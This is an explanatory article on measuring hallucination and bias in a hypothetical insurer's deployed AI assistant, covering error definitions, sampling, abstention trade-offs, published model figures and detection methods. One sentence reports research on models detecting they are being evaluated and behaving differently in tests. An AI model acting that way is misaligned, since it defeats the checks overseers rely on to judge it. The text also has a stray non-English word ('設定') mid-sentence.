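# Monitoring hallucination and bias in deployed AI assistants: metrics, sampling and risk frameworks

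## What is monitored after release, and why

Monitoring an AI assistant means measuring how it performs while people are using it. An organisation whose assistant answers customers, patients or citizens in ordinary language needs to know how often the answers are false and whether some people get worse answers than others. It cannot rely on users to report these problems, because a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one and users often have no reason to doubt it.

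A hypothetical home insurer has a website assistant that gives 200,000 answers a month, 85% in English and 15% in Spanish. Of these answers, 3.9% contain at least one claim that is false or unsupported by the insurer's documents, which is 7,800 faulty answers a month, or about 260 a day. The insurer's staff can get the volume and languages from their records, but not the share of faulty answers. At three minutes per answer, checking them all would take 10,000 hours a month, full-time work for about sixty people, so the staff will have to estimate the share from a sample.

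### What the assistant consists of

The assistant is built around a language model, a program that learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It writes an answer by making that prediction repeatedly. The insurer rents access to the model over the internet from the developer, the organisation that trained it. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in a service.

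A rented model has no reliable information about an insurer's current policies, so the insurer adds other components around it. Suppose a customer asks whether her policy covers a burst pipe. A filter checks the question and blocks it if, for example, it is abusive. Retrieval software searches the insurer's policy documents and selects a few passages that appear relevant. The model receives those passages, the question and the insurer's standing instructions (the system prompt). It may also use tools, such as a claims database lookup. The model produces an answer, a second filter checks it, and the customer sees the result.

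The answer can go wrong at any of these steps. If the retrieval software picks out last year's policy, even an excellent model will give an out-of-date answer. The whole system therefore needs monitoring, and an error rate that the developer measured on the model alone is a poor guide to the system's error rate.

### Hallucination and bias

A hallucination is a confidently stated claim that is false or that the given sources do not support. For example, if an insurance policy gives customers 60 days to report storm damage and the assistant tells a customer she has 90, that claim is false. If the assistant adds that the insurer usually pays within two weeks, the claim may well be true, but it is unsupported if the documents contain no evidence for it.

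The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the word confabulation instead of hallucination. The Generative AI Profile (2024), a volume of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, defines it as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content". The term also covers outputs that diverge from the prompt or other input, or that contradict earlier statements in the same conversation. NIST treats the problem as a natural result of how these models work. Predicting the next word from the statistics of the training text often produces a true sentence, but sometimes a false one that is just as fluent.

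Bias in an assistant is a systematic difference in how it treats groups of people. For example, an insurer's assistant might give customers who ask in English how long they have to report storm damage the deadline and a link to the form, but tell customers who ask in Spanish to call an agent. Neither answer is false, but the Spanish-speaking customers get worse service. NIST's entry, "Harmful Bias or Homogenization", covers the amplification of historical and societal biases, outputs that are too uniform, and, most relevant to the insurer, "performance disparities between sub-groups or languages".

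People disagree about when such a disparity counts as a harm because they use different baselines. NIST avoids this disagreement by choosing examples in which someone ends up worse off than they would have been without an AI system. The Spanish-speaking customer would fit this description if, before the assistant was introduced, she would have reached a bilingual agent straight away.

The same error can also be of both kinds. The insurer's overall rate would be 3.9% if English and Spanish answers were equally faulty, but also if 3% of the English answers and 9% of the Spanish ones were faulty (5,100 plus 2,700 makes 7,800). The overall rate alone doesn't show which is the case.

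### Why testing and filtering are not enough

Testing an assistant on prepared questions before release catches many problems but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose the insurer tests 500 questions, and a certain dangerous answer occurs once in every 5,000. The test has about a 90% chance of missing that answer, which will appear about 40 times a month in live use.

Filters in live use check one question or answer at a time and either let it through or block it, but they do not estimate how many bad answers they missed or how many good ones they blocked. The insurer gets those estimates from monitoring, which blocks nothing at the time of measurement, and can use them to judge how well the filters work.

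*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST in March 2026 as report AI 800-4, defines monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not, once a system is in at least partial working operation. A pilot with a few hundred customers would count. Its case for measuring after release rests on three kinds of variation that a test cannot reproduce. The model's outputs vary, since the same question can get different answers each time, so passing a test once guarantees little. The inputs also change. After a hailstorm, the insurer's customers ask about roofs in numbers and in words that nobody put in the test set. The設定 changes as well. If the insurer gives the assistant to its call-centre staff, who read the answers out over the telephone, customers no longer see the link to the policy that might have exposed a mistake.

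Rao and colleagues also cite research in which models detected that they were being evaluated, which suggests they may behave differently in tests. For a question about burst pipes, this is probably a minor concern for the insurer.

AI systems fail silently, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) puts it, whereas ordinary software tends to break visibly, with an error message that points to the fault. For example, the retrieval software returns less relevant passages, or a new filter blocks valid answers, but the service keeps running and returning plausible text. A dashboard of response times would not show the problem.

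At least one company has been ordered to pay damages for a chatbot's false answer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, used the chatbot on Air Canada's website and read in its reply that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even after flying. Another page on the site ruled out claims after travel. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the resulting small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

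Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the case isn't evidence about language models, and a small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts. But the reasoning would apply equally to the insurer's storm deadline. The order of events is also instructive. An Air Canada representative admitted the "misleading words" in February 2023, three days after Moffatt emailed a screenshot.

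### What practitioners lack

Most of AI 800-4 is about what makes monitoring hard. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside specialists, and one with 157 people from companies, universities and testing organisations. About 200 of the participants came from outside government. Rao and colleagues sorted the workshop notes and excerpts from 87 papers into themes.

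This survey of informed opinion cannot show how many organisations have a given problem. More than half of the people at the large workshop described themselves as academic researchers, and roughly a quarter as deployers or people who ran distribution platforms, though they could choose several roles. The literature search stopped in June 2025. The survey is still the most useful starting list of what practitioners found missing.

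The report divides monitoring into six categories. The right-hand column applies each of them to the insurer.

| Category | Question | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of answers with a false or unsupported claim |
| Operational | Is the service steady across its infrastructure? | Outages and slow replies |
| Human factors | Is the output good, and is the system transparent to people? | Whether customers understand the answers |
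| Security | Does the system withstand attacks and misuse? | Attempts to extract another customer's data |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Whether answers include the notices that the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether one group of customers ends up with fewer paid claims |

Neither hallucination nor bias has its own row. False answers belong mostly under functionality, with some overlap into human factors, which covers the quality of outputs. Bias is spread across several rows. A workshop participant's question about how to see whether certain groups suffer more adverse events is listed under large-scale impacts, but a gap in accuracy between English and Spanish surely belongs under functionality too. An insurer that assigned each row to a different team could easily leave nobody measuring bias.

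Three of the gaps in the report affect the insurer directly. The first is a lack of agreed methods. Participants complained of missing standards and of not knowing exactly what to measure. The second is that there are often no baselines, meaning figures for normal performance against which to judge a decline, and no thresholds at which someone has to act. The third is a shortage of ground-truth labels, which are verdicts from a trustworthy source on whether an answer was right. Rao and colleagues quote work on digital health that describes such labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". At the insurer, a label exists only after somebody who understands the policy has checked the answer against it. Customer satisfaction is a poor substitute, since the customer who was given the wrong deadline was perfectly satisfied.

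Two general frameworks outline the work but do not supply the missing numbers. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), released in January 2023, organises the handling of AI risks under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Its Generative AI Profile, released in July 2024, adds suggested actions for systems such as the insurer's assistant. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, is the international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews by which an organisation controls its use of AI. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard.

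At least one industry supervisor, the US bank regulator OCC (2026), has also written a framework that covers customer service and has a section on performance monitoring. It is meant for bank examiners, not insurance examiners.

### What the developer sees and what the deployer sees

No single organisation sees the whole assistant. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes how model providers, application builders and users each control different components. Application builders may have no insight into the model's inner workings.

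The developer has the model, the training data and the results of its own tests. It does not have the insurer's policy documents in a form it could use to judge an answer about burst pipes, and it never learns whether the customer's claim went through. Often it does not know what its model is being used for unless the deployer shares that information. Rao and colleagues cite an objection to such sharing, which is that activity logs may contain personal data that the law may forbid sharing without consent.

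The insurer, by contrast, has the conversations, the documents, its own instructions and filters, and the later history of each customer, so it can judge far better whether an answer was true. But it cannot see the model or what the developer does to it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine companies that sell access to their own models disclose about changes after release. Eight kept public release notes, but only two used them to flag changes relevant to safety. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model now answering is the one in the published safety tests.

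A model's name is not much help in telling whether the system behind it has changed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in continuous service for nineteen months while the system behind it changed across ten documented releases. Five of the nine providers documented dated versions that customers can keep using. Even then, Abraham and Bucknall point out that the version name returned with an answer is only the provider's assertion. Filters and routing (the choice of which model handles a request) can change while the name stays the same.

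One person did the scoring, using only public information, and a co-author audited the evidence. Large customers may get more information by contract. Still, the finding is consistent with *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), whose exploratory trial suggested that a hosted model's behaviour may drift without a formal version change, and that an overall score can hide a decline in one risk category. The paper proposes that deployers run their own checks against their own requirements.

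Invisible changes do not always come from the developer. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* describes an assistant whose answers got worse during a fortnight when three things changed independently: the method of indexing documents was replaced, a filter was made stricter and the instructions were edited. A deployer could have made all three changes itself and still not know which one made the answers worse. The insurer can at least record the date of every change to its documents, instructions and filters, and store the model version reported by the provider with each answer.

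## Defining and counting hallucinations

The insurer's staff can now look up which documents, instructions and model version produced each answer. Before they check any answers, they have to decide what counts as a mistake and what to divide the number of mistakes by. The 3.9% figure depends on both decisions, and other reasonable definitions could give 1.5%, 5.2% or 18% for the same month of answers.

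### What counts as an error

To find out whether the claim that the insurer usually pays within two weeks is unsupported, a checker only has to read the insurer's documents. This is usually quicker than finding out whether the claim is false, which requires the payment records.

The two checks can give different results because a true claim may be unsupported and a supported claim may be false. If an outdated brochure still gives customers 90 days to report storm damage, an assistant that repeats this matches its source but misleads the customer, and somebody has to correct the brochure. Suppose that 3,000 of the 7,800 faulty answers contain a false claim, while the other 4,800 are faulty only because the documents don't support a true claim. The insurer could honestly publish a rate of 1.5%, counting only answers with false claims, or 3.9%, counting all faulty answers.

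Researchers' definitions differ in the same way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, but note that others commonly use the word for text with no basis in the training data or the prompt. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses a definition that does not depend on truth. Under it, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. An insurer that applied this definition to its own documents would count only unsupported claims and would miss the mistake in the brochure.

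Checkers cannot spot some errors from the question and answer alone. If a customer asks what her deductible is, the right answer depends on her policy, so the checker has to know which one she holds. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their definition, but the insurer can't, because many of its customers ask about their own policies.

An answer can also mislead without containing a faulty claim. Suppose the assistant correctly tells a customer that her policy covers a burst pipe, but leaves out that she has to report the damage within 60 days. A count of faulty claims won't include this omission. To count omissions, the staff need a list of the facts that a good answer to each common question must contain. The omission rate is the share of those facts that the answers left out. The staff shouldn't add it to the hallucination rate, because the two have different denominators. But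 they need both, because if the insurer tells the assistant to keep its answers short, the hallucination rate may well fall while the omission rate rises.

Omissions can be more common than hallucinations. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested models that recommend treatment for stroke patients. Models working alone had a mean hallucination rate of 33.6% and a mean omission rate of 38.5%. When several AI agents worked on each case together, the rates were 20.6% and 24.5%.

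Citations need their own rule, because an assistant can give the correct deadline but link to the page on flood damage. The simplest rule is to treat each citation as a separate claim that the linked page supports the sentence, and to report citation errors separately from other errors. Otherwise, an assistant that cites its sources could look worse than one that cites nothing.

### Claims, answers and conversations

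The two basic rates are:

claim-level rate = faulty claims ÷ all checked claims

response-level rate = answers with at least one faulty claim ÷ all checked answers

If an answer contains k claims, and each is independently wrong with probability p, the chance that the answer contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose each of the insurer's answers contains 8 claims, and each claim has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. Then about 3.9% of answers contain an error (1 − 0.995^8). The insurer could accurately advertise that 99.5% of its assistant's claims are correct, and a critic could just as accurately reply that about one answer in 25 contains an error.

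The response-level rate therefore depends on length. At the same 0.5% error rate per claim, the chance that an answer contains an error is 1.0% with 2 claims and 9.5% with 20. OpenAI found this effect when it compared its model GPT-5.5 with the earlier GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer.

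The formula assumes that errors are independent, but at the insurer they often won't be. If the software retrieves last year's policy, most of the claims in the answer may be wrong. The insurer's 200,000 answers contain 1.6 million claims, of which 8,000 are faulty. Independent errors would mostly fall in separate answers, which gives the 3.9%. If the faulty claims came four to an answer, only 2,000 answers, or 1%, would contain any. If every claim in a faulty answer were wrong, the rate would be 0.5%.

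Staff can't calculate the rate of faulty claims from the rate of faulty answers, or the reverse, without knowing how errors cluster, so they should count both directly. The number of faulty claims per faulty answer also helps with diagnosis. A number close to one suggests isolated errors, while three or four suggests a failure upstream, such as in retrieval.

If each answer independently has a 3.9% chance of containing an error, a customer conversation with five answers has an 18% chance of containing at least one. But an assistant that gives the wrong deadline in its second answer may well repeat it in the fourth. Such repetition would lower the 18% figure, because the same number of errors would fall in fewer conversations.

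The hallucination rate also depends on which answers are counted in the denominator. Some answers are only greetings, thanks or requests for a policy number, and make no factual claims to check. If these made up a quarter of the insurer's answers, the same 7,800 faulty answers would be 5.2% of the 150,000 that assert facts. This rate is better for tracking quality over time, because the rate over all answers falls whenever customers make more small talk.

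### Declining to answer

An error rate means little without the abstention rate. An assistant that refuses every question makes no errors, and one that declines half of all questions at random halves its error rate, measured over all questions, without becoming more reliable.

Developers' incentives have mostly favored models that guess over models that abstain. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 10% sure of an answer gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by leaving a blank, so abstaining is never the best choice. Of ten popular AI benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date,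 and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that generating valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, and that a model's rate of generated errors is roughly at least twice its error rate on that yes-or-no task. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Retrieval helps when it finds the right passage, but when it finds nothing, a model that has learned to guess will still be inclined to guess.

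They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

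The insurer can use the same arithmetic to judge a more cautious assistant. Suppose new instructions make the assistant decline 40,000 questions a month, of which it would have answered 3,000 wrongly and 37,000 correctly. The number of faulty answers drops from 7,800 to 4,800, and the response-level rate from 3.9% to 2.4%. These figures leave out the correct answers the insurer gave up, more than 12 for each wrong answer it avoided. The change is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does over 12 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.925. That may well be true for questions about storm deadlines, but it surely isn't for questions about office opening hours.

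OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* gives a real example of the same trade-off, using a benchmark of short factual questions called SimpleQA. OpenAI's model o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model was slightly more accurate across all questions. Among the questions each model attempted, o4-mini got 76% wrong and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 54% wrong. The newer model was therefore more reliable when it did answer, but this improvement was much smaller than the drop from 75% to 26% across all questions.

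Newer models know more, but their scores are still hard to interpret. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of test results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on a revised version of SimpleQA. On a deliberately hard test in 12 languages, the model had the lowest share of incorrect answers, 12.1%, and tended to answer "unsure". Readers would need to know how often it answered "unsure" to judge the 12.1%.

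A deployer can also cause guessing by accident. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the testing document released with GPT-5.2, describes an experiment in which researchers asked about images they had removed. GPT-5.2 Thinking answered anyway in 54% of cases. When the prompt imposed a strict format, such as only a whole number, it did so in 88.8%. An insurer whose instructions demand a short, definite reply may make it harder for the assistant to admit that it doesn't know.

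For each period, the insurer should report the shares of factual questions that the assistant answered without error, answered with an error and declined to answer, along with the error rate among the questions it attempted. It should also check whether the refusals were justified, because an assistant that refuses to state a deadline printed in the policy has also failed the customer.

### Published measurements

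OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) contains some of the most relevant figures, because OpenAI tested its models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. An automated grader with web access looked for factual errors in the answers and classed them as minor or major. The results below come from the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The two GPT-5 models replaced GPT-4o and o3 respectively.

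| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The last column shows that gpt-5-main made fewer correct claims per answer than GPT-4o, so some of its improvement at the response level came from making fewer claims overall.

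One error column gives the share of claims that are wrong, and the other gives the share of answers with at least one major error. For gpt-5-thinking, the claim-level rate is 4.5%. With about 7.5 claims per answer, that rate would put an error in about 29% of answers if errors were independent. The published answer-level rate is only 4.8%, partly because it leaves out minor errors and perhaps also because errors cluster in the same answers. The figures don't show how much each factor contributes.

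The grader's accuracy is also uncertain. People who independently judged the claims it had picked out agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to be better than the people at finding errors. Even if so, disagreement on a quarter of claims is a lot when the rate being measured is 4.5%. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the rates themselves, provided the grader makes similar mistakes on all the models.

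OpenAI repeated this kind of test for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The news site Aigazine reports that 0.8% of claims were wrong and 5.8% of answers had a major error. OpenAI reports that, with web browsing, under 1% of claims were wrong in each of five subject areas, including law and finance. In the same comparison, the older GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1% of claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of answers. In August, its error rate for claims had been four times as high, but its rate for answers had been a third lower. The model may have changed, since OpenAI tests the latest versions of its older models. But a change in the model alone seems unlikely to move the two rates so far in opposite directions, so I suspect that the prompts or the grading changed too.

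OpenAI's later tests are even harder to compare with these. It tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the latter released in September 2026, on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the new answers contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates do not represent ordinary use, because it chose conversations prone to hallucination. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *GPT 5.5* that such a test should also give any new model a small edge, since it consists of cases that an older model got wrong.

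The measured improvement also depends on the choice of prompts. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, but only 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations. Outsiders can't always check how OpenAI arrived at its numbers. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI does not always properly explain in the GPT-6 Astra card how it ran its evaluations.

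In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages, and assessed more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The EBU (2025) reports serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. ASIS International reports that 81% of answers had some problem when less serious issues are included.

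The reported rate for the same set of answers could therefore be 20%, 45% or 81%, depending on which problems are counted. This choice also affects how the products rank. The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25% of each other assistant's, so Gemini's poor overall result was largely due to sourcing. Their accompanying toolkit also lists refusals to answer legitimate news questions and an over-confident tone as problems, which a count of false claims would leave out.

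In a smaller BBC study of questions about its own news, published in February 2025, 51% of answers had significant issues. The comparable figure in the later study was 37%. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* mentions that the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, which would be more useful for monitoring than another one-off study.

In medicine the spread is wider. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that range must reflect real differences between systems and tasks, but even a single model's rate can vary widely. The first four rows below are all for gpt-5-thinking. The third row comes from *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, OpenAI's chart of results on two public sets of prompts that ask for long factual answers, including biographies.

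| Test | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-like prompts, with browsing | Claims with any factual error | 4.5% |
| ChatGPT-like prompts, with browsing | Answers with a major factual error | 4.8% |
| Prompts for long factual answers, with browsing | Claims with a factual error | 0.7% to 1.0% |
| SimpleQA, without web access | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 40% |
| News questions to four assistants | Answers with any significant issue, including sourcing | 45% |

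None of these numbers is a suitable target for the insurer, because its customers ask about their own policies, its assistant works from a fixed set of documents, and its definition of a hallucination includes unsupported claims that are true. The most useful comparison is with the assistant's own result from the previous month, measured the same way.

### Rare but severe errors

Even a well-defined rate counts all errors equally. A customer may waste a trip if an assistant gives her the wrong closing time for an office, but she may lose her whole claim if it gives her the wrong deadline. Critics of a single overall rate object that frequent small errors will outweigh rare serious ones in the total, so the rate can improve while customers come to more harm.

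Suppose the current assistant gives 7,800 faulty answers a month, of which 78 are severe, and a new version gives 6,000, of which 300 are severe. The overall rate of faulty answers falls from 3.9% to 3.0%, but the number of customers at risk of a serious loss almost quadruples.

The usual response is to sort errors by severity and weight them. The insurer might call an error minor if a customer who relied on it would lose only a little time, and severe if she could lose money, cover or safety. The class should depend on the consequences of acting on the answer, not on how wrong the text looks, because a severe error can be a single wrong number, such as 90 days instead of 60. If a severe error counts as much as 100 minor ones, the current assistant scores 15,522 and the new version 35,700, so the new version is clearly worse.

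The weakness is that somebody has to choose the weights. If a severe error counted as only five minor ones, the scores would be 8,112 and 7,200, and the new version would come out better. The two versions tie at a weight of about nine. That break-even weight is more helpful than either score, because the managers only have to decide whether a lost claim is worse than nine wasted trips.

Kalai and colleagues accept that penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical for general benchmarks because the harm depends on the application and the users. The insurer is much better placed to set weights than a benchmark designer, because it has one application, knows its customers, and can look up what a rejected storm claim costs them. It should still publish the number of errors in each class beside the weighted score, so that anyone who disagrees with the weights can apply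 their own.

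## Checking answers for false or unsupported claims

The insurer's staff can look for errors by reading the answers themselves or by using software to flag suspect ones. Either method can be judged by its sensitivity, the share of faulty answers it flags, and its specificity, the share of sound answers it passes. Both figures are needed, because a program that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of zero.

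### Human review

A reviewer needs the question, the answer, the customer's policy, the documents in force that day and a rubric, which is a written set of rules for marking answers. The insurer's rubric could require her to list the claims in each answer and mark each one as supported by the documents, contradicted by them, missing from them, or not needing support (a greeting, for example). If the documents support or contradict a claim, she copies out the sentence that decides it. This takes time, but it lets a colleague check her verdict in seconds. The rubric also needs rules for borderline cases, because two reviewers could disagree about a claim if, for example, the figure in the policy is 60 days and the assistant says "about two months".

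Two reviewers should mark each answer separately, and an adjudicator, usually someone senior, should decide where they differ. How often they agree is a test of the rubric. But the raw rate flatters them, because most answers are sound, and two people who pass nearly everything will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

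Suppose two reviewers mark 200 answers. Both flag the same 6, each flags 4 that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 186. They agree on 192 of the 200 answers, or 96%, but on 6 of the 14 that at least one of them flagged. Each reviewer flags 5% of the answers and passes 95%, so by chance they would agree on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5%. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

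That is about what researchers get on real conversations. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025), three trained annotators marked the same 200 chats between people and language models. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.591, which by convention counts as moderate. The lead annotator settled the disagreements, and one person then marked another 200 chats alone. The insurer's reviewers should be able to reach higher agreement because they check answers against a fixed set of documents. If they don't reach it, the rubric is probably too vague.

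A high kappa doesn't prove that the verdicts are right, because both reviewers may trust the same outdated brochure. People also overlook errors, as OpenAI concluded when it compared its automated grader with human checkers. Human review is slow, too. At three minutes per answer, two reviewers who each mark the same 500 answers need 50 hours between them, not counting the adjudicator's time.

### Splitting answers into claims

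Software can follow much the same procedure. FActScore, a 2023 method for checking biographies, uses a language model to break a text into atomic facts, statements that each contain a single piece of information, and checks each one against a source. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes how two later methods tried to improve on it. SAFE, from 2024, first rewrites vague references, so that "you can also do it online" might become "customers can report storm damage online". It then drops facts that are irrelevant to the question and looks up the rest on Google, searching up to five times per fact. VeriScore's developers objected that SAFE's relevance step also removes many checkable claims. Their method extracts only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret them.

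Current versions mostly use better models or try to cut the cost. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) ran SAFE and VeriScore with GPT-5.4, partly because one of its text collections covers 24 languages. FaStFact, which *ElementCheck* (2026) uses for comparison, extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips some searches when the model is already confident. An insurer should be wary of skipping those searches, because it most needs to find the mistakes that a model makes confidently.

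Splitting can itself introduce errors. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a method for checking veterinary answers, reports a manual inspection of 120 split segments that found problems in 11, most of them minor; in five, the meaning had shifted slightly. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites evidence that splitting too finely can make fact-checking worse. The choice of splitter also matters. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a model trained to split claims raised the average of sensitivity and specificity to 71.4%, while the FActScore and VeriScore splitters stayed below 70%.

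Under the usual rule, which *DeepFact* (2026) applies to sentences, a text fails if any claim in it fails. A checker that wrongly flags 1% of sound claims will therefore wrongly flag 7.7% of sound answers if each contains 8 claims (1 − 0.99^8). That is about twice the insurer's true error rate.

The insurer would have to search its own documents rather than the web. A web search wouldn't find the customer's policy, and it could easily turn up a rival insurer's page that seems to confirm the wrong deadline. An answer with eight claims, at up to five searches each, would take up to 40 searches. That is practical for a sample but probably not for all 200,000 answers.

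### Comparing answers with the documents

A cheaper check compares the answer with the passages the assistant retrieved. An entailment model does this by judging whether one text follows from another. A well-known example is MiniCheck (2024), trained on synthetic data to judge whether a document supports a claim. An automated grader does the same job using a general-purpose language model and written instructions.

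The wording of those instructions makes a large difference. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, tested seven sets of instructions on about 400 answers that people had already marked. GPT-4o passed 98% of the faulty answers with one set and 18% with another, which included a double-check. With the second set, however, it also flagged 39% of the sound answers.

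GPT-4o is an old model, but newer graders also make many mistakes. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a December 2025 update, tested graders on 320 human-marked answers and chose GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The published scores imply that GPT-5 flagged 68% of the faulty answers and passed 73% of the sound ones, while Gemini flagged 49% and passed 83%. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 72% of answers and Gemini on 76%. Since 79% of the answers were sound, a grader that passed everything would have scored higher than either, so overall accuracy isn't a useful measure here.

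If a grader performed as well as GPT-5 did in the FACTS test, it would flag about 5,300 of the insurer's 7,800 faulty answers in a month, along with some 52,000 sound ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. In the FACTS test, 40% of GPT-5's flags were right. The share would be lower at the insurer only because faulty answers are rarer there. A grader may well do better on a few short policy passages than on the FACTS documents, which run to 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments), but the insurer can't assume that it will.

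FACTS also penalizes answers that avoid errors by being vague. The graders separately judge whether each answer addresses the request, and answers that don't are counted as inaccurate. This lowered scores by 1% to 5% in the first version.

In *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, Biswas and Vernier describe how Datadog, which sells monitoring software, built its own detector. The grader, a language model, must list every disagreement between the answer and the documents, quote both texts, and classify the disagreement as a contradiction or an unsupported claim. Customers can choose to see only contradictions. The grader can drop a disagreement if quoting the two texts shows that they agree after all. A smaller model then puts the result into a fixed format.

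Using GPT-4o, Datadog's detector found 83% of the faulty answers in RAGTruth, a collection of human-marked answers that models wrote from supplied documents, and 79% of its flags were right. With a competitor's instructions, the same model found 68% of the faulty answers, and 91% of its flags were right. Neither set of instructions is better in general, since Datadog's finds more errors and the competitor's raises fewer false alarms. Datadog was testing its own product, and the competitor's instructions did slightly better on a second, partly synthetic collection.

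All these methods assume that the documents are correct, so they would miss the mistake in the outdated brochure.

### Measuring the model's uncertainty

Some methods need no documents. They rely on the idea that a model which is guessing will often guess differently the next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, generate several answers to the same question and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong in one group if each implies the other, so "60 days" and "You have 60 days" count as one answer. The semantic entropy is

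SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of meaning c. In the simplest version, which needs only the text of the answers, p(c) is the share of answers in that group.

Suppose the insurer's assistant answers the question about storm damage five times. Three answers say 60 days, one says 30 and one says 90. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95. If all five answers differed, it would be 1.61. It would be zero if all five said 60 days, but also if all five said 90. The method measures only consistency, so it misses errors that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the method only for arbitrary errors.

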